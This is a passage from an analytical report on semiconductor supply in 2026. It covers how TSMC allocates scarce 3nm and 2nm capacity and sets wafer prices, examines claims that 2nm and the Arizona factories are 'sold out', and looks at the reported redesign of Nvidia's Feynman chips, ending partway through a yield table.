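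Intel still has to show that it can produce these packages in large numbers. Its foundry business earned only $307 million from outside customers in 2025, mostly from advanced packaging. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 mm on each side by early December. Intel had also tested HBM from all three makers for packages of this kind. First batches are far smaller than the volumes Google or Microsoft would need. In October an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over if a competitor failed to deliver. Wei did not answer directly, but said getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority.

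#### Why TSMC welcomed a competitor

In July Wei said he hoped EMIB-T would succeed. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers, and an accelerator that Intel packages can still contain TSMC's dies. A customer that cannot get CoWoS capacity may not order those dies at all, so Intel's packaging can help TSMC sell more wafers.

Intel's packaging helps TSMC sell more wafers only while packaging is a tighter limit than wafer supply. If TSMC is already selling every 3nm wafer it can make, Intel only takes packaging revenue from it. Wei's welcome therefore makes most sense if he believed his own statement that packaging was holding his customers back.

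Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether a customer who began with Intel's packaging might later buy its wafers too. Wei replied that the two businesses were separate, and that otherwise ASE would have become a competitor in wafers. The comparison is weak because Intel has advanced wafer factories and ASE does not. A customer already sending its dies to Intel for packaging would find it easier to try an Intel wafer process for one of them.

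## How TSMC divides scarce 3nm capacity and sets prices

When customers ask for more 3nm wafers than TSMC can make, TSMC has to decide each customer's allocation, or how many wafers it gets. TSMC doesn't publish its contracts or any rules for these decisions, so the evidence comes from its earnings calls, analysts' models and customers who got less than they wanted.

### From a forecast to an allocation

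TSMC starts allocating capacity years before production. Customers share their product plans, and TSMC compares their combined demand with its own estimate of the market. On TSMC's July call, Wei said that developing a technology and a product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume now takes more than five years. He also cited a customer who said that a buyer unhappy with its chosen process can't easily switch to another supplier.

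Some customers also help to develop the process. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of Apple engineers working at TSMC's headquarters, where they helped to develop the design kits, the files of rules and models that a designer needs to use a process. Apple then bought more than half of the early output of every new node from 2014 onwards. Yields on a new process are poor at first, and TSMC improves them by studying flaws in the wafers it makes. By buying so many early wafers, Apple paid for much of that learning and got the process before most of its rivals.

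Large customers also commit money in advance. Apple's purchase obligations to all its manufacturers grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, and had fallen to $56.2 billion by 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues write that for over a decade only Apple could prepay for new capacity on the scale TSMC needed, but that Nvidia now can too. Such commitments reduce TSMC's risk in building capacity for those customers.

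The customer sends the finished design to TSMC (a step called tape-out) and orders wafers. TSMC can still adjust the amounts. Wei said in July that the company was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Extra wafers for Rubin GPUs are of little use without extra wafers for the Vera CPUs in the same racks.

TSMC can't simply cut every request by the same proportion, because that would give every customer a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it has 100 wafers, one customer needs 80 and another needs 60. If both ask for what they need, they get 57 and 43. If the larger customer asks for 160 instead, it gets 73 and the other gets 27. This incentive helps to explain why TSMC revises its customers' forecasts downward and inspects data centres.

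### The report about "loyal" customers

The phrase "long-term, loyal" comes from Zuhair's account of the March DIGITIMES article, which relied on chip design companies. In a passage Zuhair quotes, DIGITIMES described rising prices and companies that struggled to win business because they lacked capacity. It reported that getting supplies and capacity had become these companies' biggest operational problem. The passage names no favoured customer.

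Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom all had chips on TSMC's 3nm node alongside Apple and Nvidia. Kundojjala and colleagues count 45 customers in 2025 at Fab 18, the Tainan complex that makes most of TSMC's 3nm wafers, up from four in 2020. Zuhair, who named Apple and Nvidia as likely winners, wrote that they had "exclusive access to production lines", which is wrong for 3nm as a whole.

On TSMC's April earnings call, Wei said "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". This can't be literally true, because a company with too few wafers has to choose how to divide them. He may have meant that TSMC follows the plans it has already made with each customer.

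Some evidence suggests that TSMC does not punish customers for using a competitor. Nvidia was, by most accounts, one of TSMC's two best-supplied customers even though it was buying a new AI chip, the LPU, from Samsung. When the analyst Charles Shi asked about the LPU later in the call, Wei answered that TSMC was working with its customers on the next generation.

Chiam and colleagues instead forecast that AI chips would crowd out phone and computer chips on N3, which amounts to TSMC serving AI customers first. A small company that designs chips for consumer devices would have seen much the same result whether TSMC favored AI customers or long-standing ones, because Nvidia is both.

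A strict "AI first" policy would also be hard to apply, because TSMC can't tell CPUs meant for AI servers from those meant for ordinary ones, as Wei admitted in April. Phone makers were losing share, but TSMC had not given them the lowest priority. In January, chipmakers told TechNode that flagship phone processors were among the products that had filled the 3nm lines, along with Nvidia-style GPUs and the cloud companies' own AI chips.

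### Apple and Nvidia

Apple's position at TSMC had weakened before the March reports. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, published in January, reported that Wei visited Apple's headquarters in August 2025 and told its executives to expect the largest price rise in years. Culpium's sources said that Apple now had to fight for capacity, and that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. Wendell Huang declined to discuss the ranking with Culpium. A few days later, Wang's *Nvidia challenges Apple's longtime TSMC priority* also said that Apple was losing the preferential access it had held for more than a decade. The two reports came so close together that they may not be independent.

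Kundojjala and colleagues still ranked Apple as TSMC's largest customer for 2025, with spending of $24 billion, or about 20% of TSMC's revenue. This is compatible with Culpium's account, since Nvidia could have been the largest customer in one or two quarters but not over the whole year.

TSMC could once give Apple first choice of its newest node without taking capacity from Nvidia, whose accelerators used a process one or two generations older. Once the accelerators moved to 3nm, every 3nm wafer for Apple was one that Nvidia could not have. This competition was enough to end Apple's privileged position, even if TSMC valued Apple as much as before.

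TSMC also has good reasons to look after Apple. According to Culpium, at least a dozen TSMC factories make chips for Apple, while Nvidia's orders are concentrated at or near the newest processes. If AI spending fell, Apple would still fill many production lines. Culpium gives no example of TSMC turning down an Apple order, and according to Chen, Apple was still a dominant user of TSMC's advanced capacity in September. Losing first claim on capacity probably meant higher prices and harder negotiations for Apple, and perhaps fewer extra wafers when it wanted them.

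### New projects and changes during the year

Companies that were only beginning to plan a 3nm product did worse. TechNode reported in January that TSMC had paused new 3nm projects and was steering them towards 2nm. The pause did not affect products already in production or close to it.

Switching a chip design to 2nm takes more work the further along the design is. A company that has only outlined its chip loses little work by choosing 2nm, though it will probably pay more per wafer. A company with a nearly finished layout has to redo much of it. It therefore made sense for TSMC to steer the newest projects to 2nm first.

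Wei says customers need two to three years to prepare, so a project that began in January 2026 would not have needed many wafers before 2028. Turning it away did not ease the 2026 shortage, but it kept TSMC from promising 3nm wafers that it did not then plan to have the capacity to make. That reason for refusing new projects weakened in April, when TSMC decided to build three more 3nm factories.

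Zuhair wrote in March that the shortage was forcing companies to make "aggressive changes" to their product plans, but gave no examples. A small chip designer could delay a product, keep it on an older node, accept a smaller volume or try another foundry.

TSMC also moved capacity between customers during the year. Chen reported in September that TSMC had adjusted its allocations because large customers changed their orders and how they arranged wafer supply and packaging. Amazon, for example, gained 3nm capacity. Chen's headline also links the shifts to Google's TPU programme and to MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, but it is unclear from the headline whether either gained or lost wafers.

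### What decided who was served

Loyalty alone explains little about how TSMC allocates capacity. Nvidia has been a TSMC customer for much longer than Apple, according to Culpium, but Apple had first claim on new nodes for a decade. In 2015 Apple split one generation of chips between TSMC and Samsung, and Samsung got more than 60% of the work, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. TSMC still continued to favour Apple for the next ten years.

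The size of a customer's orders better explains how TSMC divides its capacity, because it accounts for both Apple's old position and Nvidia's new one. The argument is partly circular, though, because the wafers TSMC allocates to a company help determine how large a customer it becomes.

There is less evidence that profit per wafer guides how TSMC divides capacity. A 3nm wafer costs TSMC roughly the same to process whoever designed the chips on it, so differences in profit come mainly from differences in price, which are secret. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Nvidia as the source of TSMC's higher-margin growth. But TSMC's CFO, Wendell Huang, said in April that the gross margin on 3nm would not reach the company's average until the second half of 2026. If TSMC had cared mainly about its short-term margin, it would have had little reason to convert 5nm lines, whose equipment it had largely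 paid off, into 3nm ones.

Early commitment fits the most cases as an explanation for who gets wafers. TSMC continued with projects already under way and turned away those that had barely started, and Amazon received more wafers after it handed over more finished designs. This would also explain why everyone else saw the customers who got wafers as "loyal", because anyone with a 3nm product ready for mass production in 2026 must have been working on it with TSMC since about 2023 or 2024.

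The effects of size and commitment are hard to separate, however, because the customers that can commit tens of billions of dollars are also the largest. No public record allows a comparison between a large and a small customer whose designs were ready at the same time and who offered the same guarantees in proportion to their orders. If TSMC cut the small customer's request by a larger percentage in such a case, that would show that size itself mattered.

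### Wafer prices

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but its accounts allow a rough estimate of the average for 3nm. In the second quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue, or about $10.9 billion if wafers made up 90% of TSMC's total revenue of $40.2 billion. TechNode's sources put 3nm capacity that quarter at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month, which implies an average price between $21,000 and $23,000. The average could be somewhat higher, because TSMC started many of those wafers in the first quarter, when it had less capacity.

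TechNode's sources said in January that TSMC had already raised its 3nm prices, and in June TechNode reported that insiders expected another increase. *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) reported increases that same month for every process at 7nm and smaller, which together bring in about three-quarters of TSMC's wafer revenue.

On 21 July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported price increases for 2027 that would also cover older processes. Accounts of its story disagree on whether TSMC had finished negotiating with customers. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) reported that it had, but 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, wrote that the talks were still going on. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, also reported a premium for customers who want more capacity for high-performance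 chips than they originally requested. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of higher prices.

| Date of report | Reported increase | Applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | "Largest" in years, no percentage | Apple, told in August 2025 | Culpium |
| January 2026 | No percentage | 3nm | TechNode |
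| June 2026 | Up to 15% | 3nm, second half of 2026 | TechNode |
| June 2026 | 5–10% | All advanced nodes | Uko |
| July 2026 | Up to 10% | Advanced and older nodes, from 2027 | TechNews, 박 |
| July 2026 | 5–10%, plus 10–15% on extra volume | Advanced nodes, 2027; the premium applies to high-performance chips | Shilov |
| November 2026 | Up to 20% | Wafers in general, from early 2027 | TechSpot |

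Several of these reports probably describe the same increase, so the figures should not all be added together. But a 3nm customer that paid the full 15% increase in late 2026 and another 10% in 2027 would pay 26.5% more than before the two increases. With the highest premium, it would pay about 45% more for wafers beyond its original request.

TSMC told reporters that it does not comment on pricing policy, but that it bases prices on long-term strategy and value to customers, not short-term market conditions. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called its pricing "not opportunistic". Nikkei attributed the planned increase to higher costs for materials, equipment and overseas factories. In October, Wei said pricing was flexible and depended on the technology and where TSMC made the wafer, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44%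 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

TSMC's gross margin is a weak check on the reported 15% price rise. A 15% rise on every 3nm wafer from July, with costs unchanged, would have raised the gross margin by about 1.3 percentage points. The margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter, but TSMC had expected the start of 2nm production to lower it by three to four points, so other factors added back roughly two. The price rise could account for more than half of that, but so could the higher productivity and strong demand that Huang had predicted in July.

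### Why TSMC rations as well as raising prices

In 2026, TSMC charged far less than the price at which demand would have fallen to match supply. On the July call, the analyst Robert Sanders said he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number, but called the gap "very big".

The price needed to close such a gap depends on how strongly customers react. If demand exceeds supply by a fraction $g$, and a 1% price rise reduces demand by $\varepsilon$ percent, the price has to be multiplied by

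$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}} = (1 + g)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

| Fall in demand for each 1% rise in price | Price needed to close a 30% gap | Price needed to close a 50% gap | Demand removed by a 15% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 13% |
| 0.5% | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 7% |
| 0.25% | 2.9 times | 5.1 times | 3% |

Price increases probably do little to reduce customers' orders in the short run, because moving a finished design elsewhere takes years and wafers are a small part of an AI accelerator's cost. On a $22,000 wafer that yields 15 Rubin GPUs, a 15% increase adds $220 to the cost of each GPU, whose memory alone costs more than $4,000. Increases of that size raise TSMC's revenue but do little to shorten the queue for capacity.

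Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive it. He was joking about the profits of memory makers, who had let their prices soar, so he may not have calculated the price at which demand would match supply. Even so, his numbers are close to those in the bottom row of the table.

A large price increase would mainly hurt phone makers. If the wafer price rose from $22,000 to $88,000, each Rubin GPU would cost Nvidia $4,400 more. A 100 mm² phone processor would cost about $115 more, an increase few phone makers could absorb. TSMC would sell nearly all its 3nm wafers to AI companies and lose many of the customers it would need if AI spending fell. Rationing lets TSMC keep supplying some of those customers during the AI boom.

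A sudden price rise would also lead customers to look for a second supplier before they start their next design. A company that has spent two or three years preparing a chip for 3nm has no practical alternative by the time it needs wafers, so TSMC could then charge it far more. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Wei's remarks about "trustable" partners are good public relations, but they also describe a sensible policy for a company that depends on designs begun years in advance. Memory makers can raise prices with less risk of driving customers away, because one company's standard DRAM can usually replace another's.

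TSMC's gross margin still rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, though the company attributed this mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. By October, supply-chain sources thought TSMC was using its bargaining power more openly, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

The premium that Shilov reported combines rationing with a market price. A customer pays close to the old price for the wafers it planned and considerably more for any extra. That protects companies that planned ahead but also gives them a reason to request too many wafers at the start. TechSpot reported that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance, which would discourage excessive requests if customers lost their money on wafers they did not take.

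## What "2nm sold out through 2028" means

Customers try to reserve capacity early when they expect rationing and higher prices for late requests. By March 2026, they had reportedly reserved all of TSMC's 2nm wafers through 2028. Large customers could plausibly have requested everything TSMC planned to make, but they are much less likely to have paid for it, because most of that capacity did not exist yet and TSMC normally asks for payment only about six months before production.

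### Where the date came from

Chosun Ilbo, like most outlets, took the claim from the Economic Daily News. It quotes only one person, an unnamed semiconductor industry source, who talks about what Samsung still has to prove and not about TSMC's bookings. PC Gamer then reported that, according to Chosun, "multiple sources" had described the demand, which makes the evidence sound broader than it was.

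The Taiwanese report may have been about a queue of orders. GMT8 Press' *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage* (2026), a news flash from 23 March, counts A16 as part of 2nm. It says that Meta had joined the competition for wafers and that the queue now extended past 2028. The length of the queue matters to a new customer, but it doesn't show how firmly the companies in it have committed. The English versions also mixed "until 2028" with "through 2028", which strictly differ by a year, and TradingPedia used both in the same article.

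Reports of how far ahead 2nm was booked had been changing for months. In December 2025, press reports said it was booked through 2026. At the start of February, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relayed a report that it was fully booked, with no end date. At the end of February, Culpium published *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, by the journalist Tim Culpan. His sources said that large blocks of N2 capacity were nearly sold out for two years, which means until early 2028, but that bookings were still available.

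Culpan's article is the best evidence of the four, because he had his own sources and explained what customers were being asked to do. Less than a month later, the Economic Daily News made a stronger claim. New orders may have taken the remaining capacity in those weeks, but it is at least as likely that the two reports referred to different kinds of booking.

TSMC does not appear to have confirmed any date through which 2nm is sold out. The company does not comment on customers or market rumours, according to 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*. The closest thing to a confirmation is a remark, reported by 정, that orders from chip designers and cloud companies let TSMC gauge demand as far ahead as 2029 or 2030. Being able to gauge demand that far ahead does not mean that TSMC has already sold the capacity.

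TSMC as a whole was almost certainly not sold out. It puts its total capacity at more than 17 million wafers a year, or about 1.4 million a month. The press expected 90,000 wafers a month from N2 at the end of 2026, about 6% of that total. In July, Wei told investors that demand for many of the older processes was "not that strong".

### From a forecast to a payment

A booking can mean several things. Culpan describes the usual sequence at TSMC:

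1. Customers say how many wafers they will need in each quarter.
2. TSMC plans its capacity and tells each customer how much it will get.
3. Customers pay for that capacity, which fixes the production schedule. In February 2026 this happened about six months before manufacturing began.

Manufacturing and packaging then took another four to six months, so a chip designer had to decide what it needed up to a year before it received the chips. A customer that needs wafers sooner can request a "hot lot", a rush order at a large premium, but TSMC does not guarantee these.

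In late February TSMC was urging customers to apply for N2 capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, five quarters away. Culpan's sources expected this to become six quarters, but the end of 2028 was eleven quarters away. For most customers, a March "booking" for 2028 can therefore only have been a forecast or an informal promise. Culpan does say that larger customers were booking two to three years ahead, and they may have had firmer commitments. TSMC can also ask for prepayments years in advance, as it did with Apple, but no public source says how much 2nm capacity such deals cover.

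Nvidia's statements from the same week also point to a shorter horizon. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had enough inventory and supply commitments to cover shipments "extending into calendar 2027". She added that Nvidia did not yet use the term "sold out" for 2027. She was talking about Nvidia's whole supply chain and its own products, so her remarks don't rule out reservations at TSMC for 2028. But she would probably have spoken differently if Nvidia had already paid for wafers that far ahead.

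Bookings also changed after March. In late September the Economic Daily News, the newspaper behind the 2028 claim, reported that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had increased their 2nm reservations by 10–20%. The same article reports that TSMC had raised its production plan in the meantime, which would have let them reserve more even if every wafer planned through 2028 had been irrevocably sold in March.

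#### Why customers reserve too much

Reserving is cheap before the payment stage, and running short is expensive. The newsvendor rule, which earlier gave the best capacity for TSMC, can also be applied to a customer. Suppose that a wafer costs 100, that each missing wafer costs the customer 300 in lost profit, and that the customer expects to need 10,000 wafers, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The best reservation depends on what it costs to give up a wafer it turns out not to need:

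| Cost of each unused wafer | Target chance of having enough | Best reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | As many as TSMC will accept |
| 5 (small deposit) | 98% | 14,300 |
| 30 (larger deposit) | 91% | 12,700 |
| 100 (full price) | 75% | 11,300 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the type of booking matters. With a 5% deposit, this customer reserves 43% more than it expects to use. If every customer did the same and TSMC accepted every reservation, a "fully booked" line would on average have orders for only about 70% of its wafers when production began.

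There are few signs that N2 bookings were badly inflated. Customers were still adding to them in September, after months in which they could have cut back, and on 2 December Lee (2026) still described 2nm as a bottleneck in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. However, inflated bookings typically come to light only when demand weakens, and demand had not yet weakened.

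### How fast N2 is growing

Two statements about N2's growth seem to conflict. In September, 정 relayed a Taiwanese report that N2 capacity would rise from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 110,000 in mid-2027, an increase of 22%. In October, according to 张, Wei told investors that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027.

Both claims can be true, because the first compares two points in time and the second compares two whole years. N2 was still new at the start of 2026, so its capacity was low for much of the year. Suppose that capacity rose evenly from almost nothing in January to 90,000 a month in December. The 2026 average would then be 45,000 a month. If capacity climbs to 110,000 by the middle of 2027 and stays there, the 2027 average would be 105,000, or 2.3 times as much.

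The result depends on where N2 started:

| Start of 2026 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 onwards | Average, 2026 | Average, 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 | 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| 15,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 | 52,500 | 105,000 | 2.0 times |
| 30,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 | 60,000 | 105,000 | 1.75 times |
| 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 2.0 times |

Given the reported figures, N2's annual capacity can more than double only if it started the year below about 15,000 wafers a month or keeps growing in the second half of 2027.

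TSMC's revenue suggests that N2 production did start the year near zero. If wafers make up 90% of total revenue, N2's shares of 3% in the second quarter and 8% in the third come to about $1.1 billion and $3.4 billion. *TSMC sees 2nm orders surge* (Chen and Chen, July 2025) gave a price of up to $30,000 for a 2nm wafer. At that price, TSMC would have sold about 12,000 N2 wafers a month in the second quarter and 37,000 in the third. Since a wafer takes about three months to make, most of these would have entered production one quarter earlier. The straight line from zero to 90,000 gives surprisingly close averages of 11,000 a month for the first quarter and 34,000 for the second. A line that began the year at 15,000 would have averaged 24,000 in the first quarter, twice what the revenue implies.

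This check is only rough because TSMC rounds the shares, large customers may pay less than $30,000, and a new line may not run at full capacity. But the revenue figures don't come from a source with a stake in the booking claims, and they fit both TSMC's statement and the press reports.

#### 90,000 or 120,000?

Reports disagree about TSMC's monthly 2nm capacity at the end of 2026. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gave nearly 100,000 wafers. In mid-September, 정 gave 90,000, and two weeks later the Economic Daily News, as relayed by 董, gave 120,000. At 120,000, TSMC would reach its 2027 target a year early, according to Eastmoney's *台积电有望提前完成明年产能目标 美银料2纳米制程营收贡献升至11%* (2026).

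Revenue through September can't settle this, because it reflects wafers that TSMC started in the first half of the year. Fourth-quarter revenue will be more informative. N2 should bring in about 11% of that quarter's wafer revenue with a steady ramp to 90,000, and about 14% with a steady ramp to 120,000. Both estimates use the same price and TSMC's sales forecast. A late jump to 120,000 would not show up in revenue until 2027.

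TSMC's public figures are consistent with either number. Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, said at the company's 2026 technology symposium that five 2nm factories would increase production at the same time this year, a first for TSMC. He expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than 3nm's in 2023, and its capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported in late July that one plant had already reached 20,000 wafers a month.

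### Apple's share of the early wafers

TrendForce also relayed a claim from the technology site Wccftech that Apple had secured more than half of the initial 2nm capacity. Neither Apple nor TSMC has confirmed this, but it fits the chips that came to market. Taiwan's Commercial Times had named Apple and Qualcomm as the main 2nm customers for 2026. cnYES's *#2奈米 新聞* lists the phone processors made on TSMC's 2nm process that appeared in September: Apple's A20 Pro, two from Qualcomm and one from MediaTek.

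Few AI companies had a 2nm product ready, so Apple's majority doesn't show that TSMC still gave it priority over them. The Commercial Times expected Google to start using 2nm in the third quarter of 2027 and Amazon in the fourth. It expected Nvidia to wait until 2028 and start with A16. Nvidia was probably already TSMC's biggest customer overall. Culpan calculated from TSMC's published data that Nvidia spent $23.3 billion there in 2025 and Apple $20.7 billion. Kundojjala and colleagues, however, ranked Apple first.

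Apple's early share is also a poor guide to 2028. If capacity rises in a straight line to 90,000 wafers a month, TSMC started about 135,000 N2 wafers in the first half of 2026. Apple's half would make about 39 million phone processors, assuming 100 mm² each and a 90% yield. If capacity then grows 70% a year, the rate Hou gave, TSMC will make about 1.6 million N2 wafers in 2028. Apple's half of the early wafers would equal only about 4% of that.

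### Selling capacity that does not exist

By the same straight-line estimate, N2 capacity was about 22,500 wafers a month in March 2026. Hou's growth rate implies an average of 130,000 a month in 2028. So if customers had booked all of 2028's output, the lines that existed in March 2026 could have made only about a sixth of it. Chen and Chen reported in 2025 a forecast of 200,000 wafers a month for 2nm and related processes by 2028, which would make the fraction smaller.

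TSMC plans its production for each future quarter, and a reservation gives a customer a claim on part of that planned output. Both sides want reservations made early, because it is risky for a customer to start designing a chip without some assurance of capacity, and for TSMC to start building a factory without some assurance of orders.

But a reservation of this kind depends on TSMC's capacity plan. If a factory opens late, TSMC must decide which customers wait. If TSMC adds a factory or gets more wafers from its existing ones, a node that was "sold out" has room again. That seems to have happened between March and September. The press estimate for the end of 2026 rose by 20–33%, from 90,000–100,000 wafers a month to 120,000, and customers increased their reservations by 10–20%. "Sold out through 2028" therefore described, at most, demand relative to the capacity TSMC was planning in March.

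### The Arizona claims

Several similar claims about TSMC's site in Arizona concern different factories:

| Date | Claim | Factory | Process | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Booked through late 2027 | First | 4nm | Last quarter of 2024 |
| May 2025 | Customers had secured the third factory and three more | Third, plus three later ones | 2nm and A16 at the third | Third: between 2027 and the end of the decade, depending on the report |
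| March 2026 | Booked before construction | Fourth | 2nm or newer | About 2030 |

The first claim has by far the best source, Wei himself. He made it at a press conference in Taiwan's presidential office, according to Shilov in *TSMC's Arizona chip fab production is sold out through late 2027*. Wei didn't name a factory, but he must have meant the first one in Arizona, since TrendForce reported at the time that the second was not due to operate until 2028. His date therefore applied to 4nm wafers from one plant that was already running, not to 2nm.

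The other two claims come from the press. In May 2025, Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's New U.S. Plants Already Fully Booked* reported that major customers had secured volumes at the third factory and at three more that TSMC had only announced. Even the third factory's opening date was uncertain. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027* (2025) relayed a report that it could open in 2027 instead of 2028, but Culpan wrote in February 2026 that volume production would begin at the end of the decade.

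The booking of a fourth factory became news in March 2026, though the previous year's report had apparently already included it. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) gives the most careful account of what the Economic Daily News wrote. Customers had gradually reserved the first three factories, and demand had now spread to processes beyond 2nm, "suggesting" that they had booked a fourth as well. Within a few days, Asia Business Daily, Chosun Ilbo and Zuhair's *TSMC’s Arizona Fabs Are So Overbooked That Customers Are Already Reserving Capacity* were reporting this inference as fact. Part of the March story was probably old, since it also repeats two forecasts from the May 2025 article almost unchanged, on the overseas share of TSMC's capacity in 2028 and the American share of its newest processes in 2030.

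TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth factory in January 2026, so a customer who "booked" it in March was requesting wafers four years ahead from a factory without a construction permit. Large American customers may well have told TSMC they wanted those wafers, which would have helped it decide to build. But the press has made the same claim about Samsung, which has far fewer customers. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* that Samsung's new factory in Texas was full, and in November cnYES relayed a Korean report that a second Samsung factory there was full before construction had started.

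## The reported redesign of Nvidia's Feynman chips

Nvidia plans to release its Feynman platform in 2028, after Rubin. According to the March report, Nvidia could not get enough wafers on A16, TSMC's 2nm-derived process for large AI chips, so it would make only Feynman's most critical parts on A16 and the rest on an older process. Nvidia may well be planning to split Feynman between two processes, but there is little evidence that a shortage forced it to.

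Nvidia announced Feynman at its GTC conference in 2025 and has released few details since. On 16 March, six days before the redesign report, NewMaxx (2026) relayed the headline *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*. It lists dies stacked on top of each other, HBM made to Nvidia's own design, and a new CPU called Rosa.

### Power from the back of the wafer

A big AI chip needs a large current because it runs at a low voltage. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts draws more than 1,300 amperes. On an ordinary chip this current enters at the top and passes down through many layers of wiring, which get thinner towards the transistors. Thin wires have more resistance, so some of the voltage is lost on the way. The signal wires share the same space, so designers can't simply make the power wires thicker.

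In outline, the factory puts A16's power wires on the back like this:

1. It makes the transistors and signal wires on the front of the wafer. heise's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* describes the transistors as largely the same as in N2.
2. It bonds the front to a blank wafer for support and turns the pair over.
3. It grinds and polishes away the original silicon until only a very thin layer remains behind the transistors.
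4. It makes contacts through that layer and builds thick power wires on the back.

A smaller voltage loss saves power because the chip can run at a lower supply voltage. Suppose the transistors need 0.70 volts and the wiring loses 0.05, so the supply has to be 0.75. If moving the power wires to the back of the chip halves the loss, 0.725 volts is enough. Power use rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so power use falls by about 6.6%. The signal wires also gain space on the front and can take shorter routes, which saves more power or allows higher speeds.

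TSMC says A16 uses 15–20% less power than N2P and fits 7–10% more circuitry into the same area. Feynman's gains over Rubin would be much larger, because Rubin uses N3P, an improved version of TSMC's 3nm process. Combining the power saving with TSMC's comparison of N2P and N3E suggests that A16 uses 46–49% less power than N3E at the same speed. The saving over N3P would be somewhat smaller.

The extra steps make A16 more expensive. IT之家's *消息称英伟达Rosa CPU采用台积电A16工艺，搭配背面供电技术* (2026) cites industry sources who said that power wiring on the back adds 15–20% to the polishing work of an ordinary 2nm process. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be Among the First to Adopt TSMC A16* (2025) relayed prices of nearly $27,000 for an Apple 2nm wafer and more than $30,000 for Nvidia's version with backside power. Phone chips draw far less current, so phone makers have less reason to pay for backside power. Tom's Hardware's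 *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC now plans separate series of processes, with a new version every year for phone and PC chips and every two years for large AI and server chips. The AI and server series starts with A16, followed by A12 in 2029.

Feynman would also break with Nvidia's habit of letting phone makers try a new process first.

### The report and its source

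According to Malik, the cnYES article of 22 March named N3P as the older process. The article credited only "industry reports", and nothing public identifies who originally made the claim or how they knew.

Deep News' *NVIDIA May Need to Redesign Feynman AI Chip Platform* repeated the Economic Daily News's account that the 2nm lines were full, without mentioning A16 or N3P. MEXC's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Falls 3% as TSMC Capacity Crunch Threatens Feynman Chip* (2026) also credited the newspaper, but added that Nvidia had already secured A16 capacity for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, and for later GPUs. Those later GPUs presumably include Feynman, which would contradict the article's headline. The Rubin Ultra claim is also doubtful, since other coverage puts that chip on 3nm.

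Only cnYES described an actual division of the chip. Most headlines about a redesign were based on the newspaper's weaker claim that one might become necessary.

### Dividing a processor between two processes

A designer who wants to use two processes first decides which circuits benefit most from the newer one. The arithmetic units benefit most because they use most of the power and shrink well. Large blocks of on-chip memory and the circuits that communicate with other chips shrink much less with each generation, so they lose less by staying on an older process. The designer puts each group on its own die and connects the dies, which can be placed side by side or stacked.

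TSMC stacks dies using a method called SoIC, which bonds one die directly onto another, or one wafer onto another, so that signals travel a very short distance between them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* explains that A16 makes this easier because it moves the power wiring off the front of the die, leaving more room there for connections to a second die.

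A split can save a surprising number of wafers. Take a processor with one 800 mm² die on A16 and move half of its circuits to N3P, where they need perhaps 25% more area. The result is a 400 mm² A16 die and a 500 mm² N3P die. With the formulas used earlier for Rubin, and 0.10 flaws per square centimetre on N3P, 1,000 working processors need:

| Flaws per cm² on A16 | A16 wafers without the split | A16 wafers with the split | N3P wafers with the split |
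|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 77 | 16 | 15 |

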